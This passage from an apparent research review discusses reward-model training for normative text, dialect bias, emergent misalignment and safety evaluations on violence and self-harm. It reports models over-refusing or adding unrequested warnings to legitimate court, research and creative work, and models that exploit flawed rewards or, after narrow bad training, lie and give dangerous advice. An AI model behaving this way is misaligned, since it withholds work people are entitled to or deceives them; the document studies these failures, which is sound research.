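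The formula implies that the first labels matter most. If p were 1, the data term would be 6.9 nats for 500 comparisons and 9.2 for 5,000, so ten times the data would raise the ceiling on the gain by only 15%. The formula also implies that a model trained on few comparisons should stay closer to its starting point, because once KL exceeds the data term, more of it can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

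However, 6.9 nats is not a reliable stopping point for norm training. The proof assumes that a label gives no information about responses outside the comparisons, whereas real classifiers are useful because they generalise. The value of p is also unknown, and acceptability has an upper limit, which a bell curve lacks.

Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels. The gains from their smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, closely followed √log M (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Log M fit almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. A straight line in M fit much worse (0.571), so returns clearly diminish, though the exact formula is uncertain.

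The fit was good from 600 comparisons upwards, with no sign of a threshold at 2,000. But each prompt in the training data had 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered only two prompts. Spreading 600 labels over hundreds of prompts might work much better, but Aouad and colleagues didn't try it. They also used no human labels, and they used best-of-n selection and reweighting of finished samples instead of training a policy.

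### Stopping, voting and asking again

The simplest remedy for overoptimisation is to stop optimising before the true score declines. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked only as early stopping. At any given KL, models trained with and without the penalty had about the same true score, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method can't simply be applied to the other.

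Someone training a model on norms can't see the true score and needs another signal for when to stop. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the training reward's score and a held-out reward model's score as a measure of overoptimisation. A batch of 100 human labels is a rougher guide. At a true share of 20%, its margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is small enough to detect the jump to 39% in the table but too large to detect the rise from 21.1% to 21.8%. Reading the highest-scoring samples takes little effort and can expose a pattern such as courteous poisoners.

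Training can also combine several reward models by penalising whatever any of them flags. If three classifiers each miss a random fifth of non-normative sentences, only 0.8% of these sentences get past all three. In the first example, this would bring the true share down to 5.7% instead of 11.7%. Combining the classifiers doesn't help if all three miss the same politely described crimes. It also increases false alarms. If each classifier independently flags 10% of acceptable text, together they flag 27%.

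Classifiers in an ensemble are likely to share many mistakes if they are trained on the same few hundred labels. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes its own reward model, describes ensembles as partial protection. It also warns that methods that keep the policy close to the preference data often miss some of the possible improvement.

Collecting new labels during training addresses the cause more directly. When training a model to summarise articles, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting judgements on the current model's text and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labellers preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained with the same number of labels on the original model's text in 64% of cases for Reddit posts and 65% for news. The new labels made no difference when the goal was positive tone or vivid description.

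Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to manage labelling during training. A bug anywhere could break the process, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model had sometimes already learned from that person's answers. They recommend working in batches instead, by training on one set of labels, collecting another set on the new model's outputs, and repeating. For normative text, with only a few hundred labels in total, it may be worth holding back a third of them for the second round.

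New labels don't help if labellers take shortcuts. In the summarising task, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, although the model mostly copied sentences from the source text. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. The same pool of labellers judged the final models, so this habit would also have raised the models' scores in the evaluation. Norm raters who skim for violent words could similarly approve the poisoned tea in both training and testing. This is a reason to use different raters for the final test and give them more time.

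### Groups and dialects

If a classifier flags harmless sentences about certain people, training on its reward makes the model avoid writing about them. Suppose it wrongly flags 40% of acceptable sentences that mention a Muslim character and 5% of other acceptable sentences. With β = 0.5, the optimum makes acceptable sentences that mention a Muslim character about a third rarer relative to other acceptable ones. The share of sentences flagged falls as intended, so the usual measure of success doesn't reveal this side effect.

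In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with toxicity. They tested GPT-2 with PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten samples. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities.

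Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on matching tweets in White-Aligned English, and at the strongest GeDi settings the ratio approached 400. Such extreme settings would make any text poor, but crowd workers noticed a difference at ordinary strength too. They compared the treated models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of untreated GPT-2, and the treated models did worse on the African American English prompts, most of all at staying on topic.

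Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Crowd workers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat mentions of these groups as a sign of toxicity. Removing comments on which annotators disagree doesn't correct misunderstandings they share. Xu and colleagues had already removed such comments, much as Frazier and colleagues did for norms, and the bias remained.

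These methods don't use reinforcement learning, but a reward learned from the same labels would carry the same errors. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found related faults in more recent reward models, which were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for text in African American Language than for text in White Mainstream English. The models often gave the dialect lower scores and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect.

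The direction of this bias varies by topic, so a developer could not remove it with a fixed correction. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), every reward model tested preferred African American English on some topics and standard English on others. When scored in isolation, words found only in African American English got higher scores than words found only in standard English. Checking a reward model's scores for individual words would therefore miss the bias that appears in whole sentences.

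With few labels, missing evidence may be a bigger problem than biased evidence. Peng and colleagues' 2020 toxicity training cut the share of toxic continuations by 20 percentage points for each of the prompts "asian" and "black". They note that their classifier had seen "black" only once in its training data and "asian" never, apparently to suggest that the method extends to unfamiliar words.

That reading is possible, because both words appeared many times in BERT's pretraining data and an insult can be recognisable whatever group it targets. But it also means that the labels could hardly correct any prejudice BERT had learned from that data. Peng and colleagues don't say how many continuations they scored, or whether people or the classifier did the scoring. If the classifier did, the measured falls in toxicity depend on how accurately it scored sentences about groups that its labels barely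 covered. Part of the falls could also have come from the model changing the subject. Even after training, half of the continuations for "black" were still toxic.

A random sample of a few hundred sentences won't fill this gap, because if 2% of sentences mention a group, 445 labels will include about nine such sentences. Researchers can instead write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group or the dialect and check whether the classifier's label changes. Raters who speak the dialect should label some of the text, and the results should include a separate false-alarm rate for each group. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that better annotation costs more, and they say that training methods that try to correct for biased labels are far from perfect.

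### A reversed sign

A reward can also be accurate and still mislead training. In their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising their code. This would normally produce gibberish, because it also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, which cancelled the first reversal and kept the text natural. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would dislike as much as possible.

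Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model soon produced only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only when the run had finished.

A better classifier would have made this worse, because reversing a more accurate reward trains the model more precisely toward what people object to. In the example with the polite crimes, reversing the yes-or-no reward at β = 0.5 would raise the non-normative share from 30% to 72%. The incident also shows that neither fluent output nor a normal KL is evidence that training is going in the right direction.

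This is one of the easier failures to catch. A program can sample continuations after the first few updates and halt training if the share flagged by the classifier has clearly risen. It has to use the classifier's labels directly, because a reward that has passed through the faulty code may appear to be improving. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop training, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can stop the line by pulling a cord. Their labellers would have needed only a few samples to notice the problem.

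### Narrow training with wide effects

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original 2025 finding that models trained to write insecure code also lied, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis, while models trained on secure code did not.

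Rewards can also cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in models trained by reinforcement learning, and in models that had received no safety training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, cite work in which models that learned to exploit flawed rewards on harmless tasks later misbehaved on other tasks. That finding is most relevant to a classifier with a blind spot, because a model that gains reward by exploiting the blind spot is also exploiting a flawed reward.

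One explanation is that the model has learned from its pretraining text what kinds of people say what kinds of things. Bad advice on one subject is typical of a malicious or careless speaker, so training on it may strengthen that whole character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" pattern in the model's activations that can increase or reduce the bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that different narrow tasks draw on a shared structure that predates the narrow training. If this is right, the wide effects and the success of small label sets may have the same cause. A few hundred judgements about stories could shift the model towards a narrator who is generally decent or one who is polite but treacherous.

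The evidence on undoing the damage is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that small amounts of harmless data can reverse it, even when the data are unrelated to good conduct. Rao and colleagues initially saw the same effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to give reckless financial advice. About 40 good examples greatly reduced its misbehaviour, and it stayed well behaved through another round of bad training.

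However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad training could misalign the model again. They conclude that both the misalignment and its reversal depend heavily on superficial features of the data. Their evidence comes from one model and eight test questions, so it casts doubt on the quick fix but doesn't rule it out.

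Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models almost stopped misbehaving on ordinary test questions. They misbehaved about ten times as often when the questions resembled the earlier coding tasks, though still only 0.41% of the time.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single training set hid far more misbehavior. Even when 90% of the examples were bad, GPT-4o misbehaved on fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But on questions that resembled the bad data, it misbehaved 22.3% of the time with only 20% bad examples.

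Intervening on the model's activations instead of retraining it also gives uneven results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), suppressing the features linked to misconduct worked most consistently for models whose bad training concerned medicine, and less well when it concerned security. Suppressing the features that most strongly caused misconduct did not always cure it.

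The mixing experiment is the closest parallel to norm training, where a flawed reward reinforces mostly acceptable text along with a small share of crimes the classifier missed. The parallel is inexact because the models in that experiment learned to mistreat the people they were answering, whereas a story model learns to describe fictional poisoners. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effects of a flawed norm reward spread in the same way. A sensible test would prompt the trained model with two sets of openings, one ordinary and one resembling the sentences the classifier is known to miss. For the example at the start, the second set would contain many scenes in which someone is making tea.

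## Descriptions of violence

The wording of a violent sentence often doesn't show its purpose. "The rebels shot forty villagers at dawn" could come from a newspaper, a history book or a thriller. "It was a disgrace that the rebels shot forty villagers" condemns the shooting, and "It was high time the rebels shot forty villagers" endorses it. All three sentences describe the same act, so a classifier that judges the behaviour described should give them all a 0. But people generally approve of reporting or condemning a massacre, and few would want a model to endorse one.

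### What the previous sentence can change

Peng and colleagues quote "Lyta accuses Sinclair of attempting to murder the ambassador" as an example of their science-fiction summaries. They don't give its label, which is hard to choose because the only certain event is an accusation. Lyta would be reporting a crime if the previous sentence were "Lyta saw Sinclair pour the poison", but framing an innocent man if it were "Lyta took the money and learned her lines". A classifier that reacts to the word "murder" would flag both versions regardless of what Lyta did.

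GPT-2 wrote "Garibaldi slaps the door behind them and locks it behind them", which Peng and colleagues list as non-normative. Slapping a door hurts nobody, so the label may depend on the verb "slaps" or on a guess that Garibaldi is trapping someone. The label would make sense if the previous sentence were "The prisoners begged to go home", but not if it were "Gunmen chased the family down the corridor", because Garibaldi would then be protecting the family.

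Human labels have the same problem. In one science-fiction item that Frazier and colleagues print, the commander Thrawn "takes advantage of their distraction to open fire on both hostile forces". The raters called this non-normative, though soldiers normally fire on hostile forces in battle. The item begins with "but", so it is apparently the second half of a sentence. Frazier and colleagues also replaced common character names, such as Darth Sidious, with pronouns. This stops a classifier from memorising who the villains are, but removes a clue that readers would use to decide whether an attack is justified.

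Missing context can also hide bad conduct. "He handed her the car keys" seems harmless unless we know from the previous sentence that she has just finished a bottle of whisky. Peng and colleagues warn that their classifier may miss such sentences, in which case GPT-2 would keep writing them.

### Characters who fight for good ends

Peng and colleagues recognise that protagonists in many stories must use violence for good ends. A reward that ignores the prompt penalises a rescuer and a murderer equally. Suppose a model writes "She shot him" in 20% of its continuations of a prompt in which a man is raising an axe over a child, and in 5% when the man is asking for directions. The classifier flags the shooting and passes everything else. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the optimal policy writes the shooting in 3.3% of continuations of the first prompt and 0.7% of the second. If the two prompts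 are equally common, about 80% of the shootings that training removes are rescues. A classifier that also took the prompt as input could leave the rescues at 20% and still lower the murders to 0.7%.

Frazier and colleagues had raters judge science-fiction events by the customs of the story's world, so a duel to the death in a warrior society might count as normative. This seems right for fiction, but raters have to know the customs of *Star Trek* or *Babylon 5*, and a single sentence rarely explains them.

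Peng and colleagues' definition refers to real life instead. If their raters followed it, the classifier learned from one standard and the evaluation used another. The classifier's label for a ritual duel could then count as an error even though it matched what the classifier had been trained to do.

### How much violence a text should contain

Removing all violence would ruin most crime stories and make a war report false. On *Plotto*, 53% of GPT-2's continuations were still non-normative after reward training. For a plot generator, that share could be too high, too low or about right, since most of the human-written test items were non-normative too and the book's theory of storytelling is that "Purpose, opposed by obstacle, yields conflict". The share is also a poor measure of violence in particular, because many of the book's conflicts involve fraud or theft.

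If researchers choose a target share, the strength of the KL penalty can aim for it. With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum divides the odds of flagged text by e^(1/β). To move from a share f to a target t, the penalty should therefore be

β = 1 / log(f(1 − t) / (t(1 − f)))

For *Plotto*, lowering the share from 73% to 50% requires a β of about 1, while a β of 0.5 would lower it to 27%. These are rough estimates because they assume that every prompt starts with the same share and that the classifier makes no mistakes. Choosing β also doesn't control which violent sentences remain. Half of a story could be flagged because it follows a murder investigation closely or because it describes torture at length.

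Human writing in the same genre gives a better target for how much violence a model should describe. Researchers could take openings from published crime stories, have the model continue them, and compare the share and severity of violence with the original continuations. In a war report, almost every sentence may need to describe violence, and a model that left out half the deaths would mislead readers. Researchers should measure endorsement of violence separately, with a target near zero, because the share of non-normative text counts depictions and endorsements together.

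### Unwanted violence in current models

Current models still produce violence where it isn't wanted, but there are few separate figures for it. The tests of AlphaAlign, for example, combine many kinds of harm into one attack success rate. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to treating violence separately because it trains models to follow written policies for particular clients. A game developer's policy allows blood, dead bodies and graphic fights, but forbids severed limbs and any promotion of violence. A public prosecutor's policy allows discussion of violent crimes, including how they were committed. An Arab children's book publisher's policy allows only general mentions of wars and heroism.

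When Jiang and colleagues used their own reward model with the game developer's policy, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model scored about 0.80 out of 1 for compliance and 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness. When an ordinary Llama model supplied the reward, compliance rose to 0.87 but helpfulness fell to 3.6. Jiang and colleagues attribute such drops to excessive caution. The policy also covers hateful and sexual content, so the violations did not necessarily involve violence.

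### Refused and softened accounts

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, a larger, automatically generated collection. A second model classifies each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count as failures. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) report that current models answer most of XSTest but still refuse prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset.

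Wuhrmann and colleagues instead selected 100 severe passages from real Swiss criminal rulings and asked five open models to summarise or translate them. Varying the languages gave 5,200 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times. Three other models judged whether each answer was a refusal or included a content warning.

| | Refused summaries | Refused translations | Summaries with a disclaimer | Translations with a disclaimer |
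|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma would score almost perfectly on a test that counted only refusals, but it added warnings to more than a quarter of its translations. Such warnings are a serious fault for a court, because the clerk asked for a translation, not an opinion on the document. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German, so the content alone can't explain its refusals.

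Only 11 of the 100 passages concern physical violence, and the other 89 describe sexual offences or abuse of minors. The table is therefore better evidence about legitimate but disturbing text in general than about violence.

In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models, with one and eight billion parameters, to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. Over 118 runs with different prompts and settings, the models refused 44% of requests on average. The reason they gave most often was the description of the shootings, which they often called too graphic. In some replies, they declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the men were describing their own injuries.

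The models refused some requests even though the prompts described them as being for research. Most runs split the interviews into sections of at most 256 tokens, so the models received each account without most of the surrounding conversation. Zhu and colleagues also found that the models almost always refused text containing racial slurs, even when the speaker wasn't using them as insults. Both models date from 2024, and larger or newer ones may refuse less.

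The newest models also refuse harmless creative work, though not always because of violence. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Claude Fable 5 rejected four of the benchmark's prompts as harmful cyber content, even on repeated attempts.

Softening is harder to count. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The model answers, but first says that urban destruction "requires a careful response" and later warns that such moves might violate safety policies. The judge counted this as a normal answer. Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to measure whether models toned down the court documents, but dropped the measure because their three judges couldn't score it consistently.

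### How aligned models tell stories

An aligned model can agree to write a story and still avoid its conflict. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) finds that in stories by GPT-4o mini, the protagonist often only hears about war. In one story, "Reports of violence in the city began to trickle in", and the violence stays in the city. The paper suggests that data filtering and safety training may be responsible, but it doesn't test either explanation.

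Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured how well models play characters of different morality. They chose 800 characters from novels, with 200 at each of four levels from moral paragons to villains. Each model received a character profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A language model then marked every inconsistency with the character from 1 to 5 for severity, and the score was

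S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the marks, Dₘ is the largest one and T is the number of dialogue turns.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. GLM-4.6 was the best of 18 models at playing villains, with 2.96, while Claude Opus 4.1 came sixteenth with 2.48. Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models worse at playing villains.

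The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The largest drop occurs between flawed and selfish characters, before the scale reaches outright villains. Villains made up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the full dataset, so models may also have seen fewer of them in pretraining. Comparing each chat model with its own base model would help separate these causes. Shorter villain scenes could also account for some of the difference, because the scoring formula's bonus for long dialogues adds 0.6 points for every four turns, which is about the whole gap between paragons and villains.

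Violence doesn't seem to be the hardest part of playing a villain. Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, whose listed traits include violent and impulsive, was among the villains that models played most faithfully. Models did worse with hypocritical and deceitful characters. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to test each other with veiled provocations, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults, shove and make threats. A count of violent sentences would penalise the scene for the added violence but wouldn't detect the missing deception.

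### What better labels would cost

Classifying passages instead of sentences would restore some of the missing context. A simpler option would be to keep labelling single sentences but show raters the two sentences before each one. Re-rating the 355 disputed science-fiction events that Frazier and colleagues discarded, this time with context, would take 1,775 judgements and show how much of the disagreement came from missing information. The classifier would then need the same context during training, and the program could supply it from the prompt.

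Whole passages would take longer to label than single sentences, and raters may agree less often because a five-sentence passage is more likely to contain both good and bad conduct. The model would also have to write several sentences before getting a reward, which makes it harder to learn which of them affected it. The five-sentence ROCstories would be a convenient place to start, though they include little violence.

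Peng and colleagues suggest a third label for neutral text. For science fiction, this would mean re-rating only the sentences labelled normative, about 280 of the 445, which would take about 1,400 judgements at five per sentence. With the new label, training could reward kindness more than harmlessness, but the label would not help with a justified killing, because that isn't really neutral.

A label meaning "depends on context" would be more useful for violence. AEGIS-2.0, one of the datasets that Jiang and colleagues used, has a similar "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous cases. The 355 discarded events could supply examples without new ratings, since their raters disagreed about them. Training could give such sentences an intermediate reward or leave them out of the update. However, some of the disagreement will come from carelessness, so the label would be noisy.

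Written policies can make the distinction that the labels do not. The safety categories in *DUAL-Bench* (2025) cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" violent crimes, so they should not cover a plain account of a murder. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a rule on depicting violence with three grades. Conveying violence through atmosphere, consequence and implication follows the rule fully, moving towards physical detail is a partial breach, and graphic torture or gore is a clear breach. That rule suits a game with a menacing villain, but a historian writing about torture would need a different one.

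Jiang and colleagues trained their reward model to read such policies. They scored the same conversation under stricter and more lenient versions of a rule, so the model would learn how the wording should change the reward. The printed loss reverses the two versions, which would train the model to give the higher score under the stricter rule. Their results show the intended order, so this is probably a misprint.

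The reward model flagged 94.6% of 166 violent examples when the policy forbade violence, 0.6% when the policy allowed it, and 31.9% when the policy contained both clauses. The model therefore responds strongly to what the policy permits. But policies that forbid or allow all violence are the easy cases, and the test doesn't show whether the model can accept a battle scene while rejecting praise for the killing. A novel narrated by a proud murderer is harder still, because the book may not endorse the crime even though its narrator does.

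The method needed no new human labels, but it used about 383,000 existing labelled examples and 83,000 preference pairs. Someone with only a few hundred labels would have to use an existing reward model like this one, and could use the labels to test it. Writers could describe each of 100 violent events in four ways, as a report, a condemnation, an endorsement and a set of instructions. Each of the 400 texts would be written to fit a known label, so raters would only need to check that the text reads as intended.

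Penalties for refusing, such as AlphaAlign's, would still not catch a model that describes a battle but omits the deaths. Rewards for single sentences are also not enough for some policies, because compliance depends on the whole story. For example, the film producer's policy in the tests by Jiang and colleagues allows fraud in a plot only if the law eventually punishes it.

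## Self-harm and abusive dialogue

Peng and colleagues give self-harm as one reason for their work. They list suicide among the behaviours that language models are likely to describe, and they cite a news report that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had suggested suicide to a user. But they report only one non-normative rate per dataset, which combines suicide with theft, rudeness and murder, so readers can't tell how often GPT-2 wrote about self-harm before or after training. The Alexa case also differs from their experiments, because Alexa was speaking to a person and GPT-2 was continuing a plot.

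### Describing, encouraging and answering

A novel can include the sentence "After the trial, Maren told her sister that she no longer wanted to live" to describe despair without recommending anything. A chatbot that tells a user "Nobody would miss you" encourages self-harm without mentioning it. When a user writes that they want to die, the chatbot has to answer, and a good answer may contain words that a cautious classifier would flag. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers it an improvement that its September 2026 model more often asks users directly whether they are having suicidal thoughts.

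A binary norm label doesn't distinguish between these cases. A classifier might well flag Maren's sentence because of its subject and accept "Nobody would miss you" because it contains no violent words. Training on that reward would remove grief from stories but not cruelty.

Counting neutral text as normative also causes a problem here that it doesn't in stories. Suppose a user writes "I don't want to be here tomorrow" and the chatbot replies "OK. Is there anything else I can help with?" The reply is polite and neutral, but it could be disastrous. A yes-or-no reward gives it the same reward of 1 as a reply that asks whether the person is safe. As in the example of the clerk, training could remove every cruel answer without making caring answers more common relative to indifferent ones.

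### Counting a rare failure

If one in 1,000 of a model's continuations encourages self-harm, the chance of finding at least one in n independent samples is 1 − 0.999^n. Even if raters find none, the rate could still be fairly high. The last column of the table gives the 95% upper limit on that rate.

| Continuations rated | Chance of finding at least one | Upper limit if raters find none |
|---|---|---|
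| 50 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 95.0% | 0.1% |

The human raters in the 2020 experiments saw at most about 300 continuations per model, so they would probably have missed a failure of this kind. Even if training had removed every case, the overall non-normative share would have fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Measuring an improvement takes far more data than finding one example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 continuations from each model. With three raters per continuation, they would need about 280,000 judgements across both models.

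Messages that suggest a risk of self-harm are rare in conversations with real users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the model answered one in 1,000 of the relevant messages badly, a reviewer reading random messages would find, on average, one bad answer in every two million messages.

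A classifier can select likely cases for review, but most of what it selects will be false alarms. If 500 in every million messages are relevant, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 10,400 messages, of which 450 will be relevant. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

The continuations the classifier passes also need checking. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 100,000 continuations, and people read them all and find 60 failures. They then read a random 1,000 of the remaining 99,000 and find none. The best estimate is 60 failures in 100,000, but the unflagged continuations could contain nearly 300 more. Reading more flagged continuations wouldn't narrow this uncertainty, and the failures a classifier misses are likely to be the subtle ones.

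### When a refusal is a bad answer

A model should refuse when someone asks for a method of self-harm, but "I can't help with that" may end a conversation with a person who has just disclosed that they are at risk. In the written rules that Mu and colleagues used as a reward, the ideal reply to such a request therefore acknowledges the person's feelings and then declines. For most other harmful requests, the ideal reply is a short apology and a refusal.

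Rewards based on detecting refusals can't make this distinction. AlphaAlign, which detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", needs a label for each prompt. If "I want to die" is labelled harmful, a bare refusal gets the full reward and "Are you somewhere safe right now?" does not. If it is labelled harmless, AlphaAlign penalises "I'm sorry you're in so much pain" as a refusal. Both errors come from treating the person's message as a request to grant or deny.

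Many people also ask about suicide for ordinary reasons, including nurses looking up warning signs and parents whose child has died. Anthropic tested the models it released in late 2025 on prompts with clear risk, harmless requests such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous cases such as fiction. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the prompts with clear risk and refused 0.075% of the harmless ones. Refusing too much is therefore no longer a large problem for these models when a single message is clearly risky or clearly harmless.

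The remaining faults are harder to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports that the model's replies in this area were often too long and roundabout, which could overwhelm someone in distress. The model sometimes speculated about which mental illness the user might have, or agreed with the user's fears about seeking help. In its September tests, Anthropic found that another model, Claude Fable 5.1, sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging it. All of these replies point the user towards help and refuse to give a method, so they would pass a test that only counted refusals or referrals.

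### How OpenAI trains and grades the replies

OpenAI says the process behind its October 2025 update starts with written guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations. Outside experts review these guides, which OpenAI uses to train and grade the model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part over several months. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach.

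The clinicians compared 630 replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide and found 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91% of the updated model's replies complied with the guides, compared with 77% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Non-compliant replies therefore fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%, which is close to the 65% reduction that OpenAI estimates for real traffic.

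The two comparisons use different earlier models. OpenAI chose the test conversations because models tended to fail on them, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of distressed users get a bad answer. The score measures agreement with guides that OpenAI wrote, and the clinicians' own ratings matched each other in only 71% to 77% of cases, a level of agreement OpenAI calls fair.

How good that agreement is depends on the share of replies that the clinicians called desirable, which OpenAI doesn't give. If they approved half, two clinicians would agree 50% of the time by chance, and their agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete) would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80%, two clinicians would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the score would be only 0.09 to 0.28. A reward built from such ratings would teach the model a good deal of one clinician's taste, unless several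 clinicians rate each reply.

OpenAI also doesn't report how many ideal replies the clinicians wrote or exactly how it used them in training. The update shows that expert-guided training can accompany a large improvement, but it can't show how few expert labels would have been enough.

### Danger that builds up over a conversation

A question about finding a new home for a dog is ordinary by itself, but it may be a warning sign of self-harm if the user wrote an hour earlier that nobody needs them any more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra did significantly better on these tests than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

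OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT would use earlier warning signs to interpret a later request. A separate model writes short factual notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations for a limited time. In tests on self-harm and suicide, safe responses rose by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones.

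These figures are relative and have no starting points, so a 50% rise could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people with an unsafe answer. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could lead the model to treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger, although OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes.

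Anthropic tests how its models handle long conversations by having experts write a description of a user, including their aims and tactics. A Claude model then plays that user, and a conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table combines results from the July and September 2026 system cards. The last column shows results with the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) from Anthropic's chatbot, claude.ai.

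| | Single messages, no system prompt | Long conversations, no system prompt | Long conversations, with the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The margins are too wide to rank these models, but the drop from the first column to the second is clear. A conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the drop. If a conversation were ten unrelated messages, each with Opus 5's success rate of 99.28%, about 93% of conversations would have no failures. The measured rate is 69%, which suggests that the simulated users' persistence or the accumulated context makes each reply harder. Anthropic reports that the September model sometimes helped before establishing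 what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

Written instructions recovered most of the loss without new training. The Opus 5 prompt tells the model, among other things, to avoid naming methods and to keep replies concise where appropriate. Like the results on latent safety knowledge, this suggests the model can already behave better than it does by default. It also means developers building on the bare model get considerably weaker behaviour than claude.ai users do.

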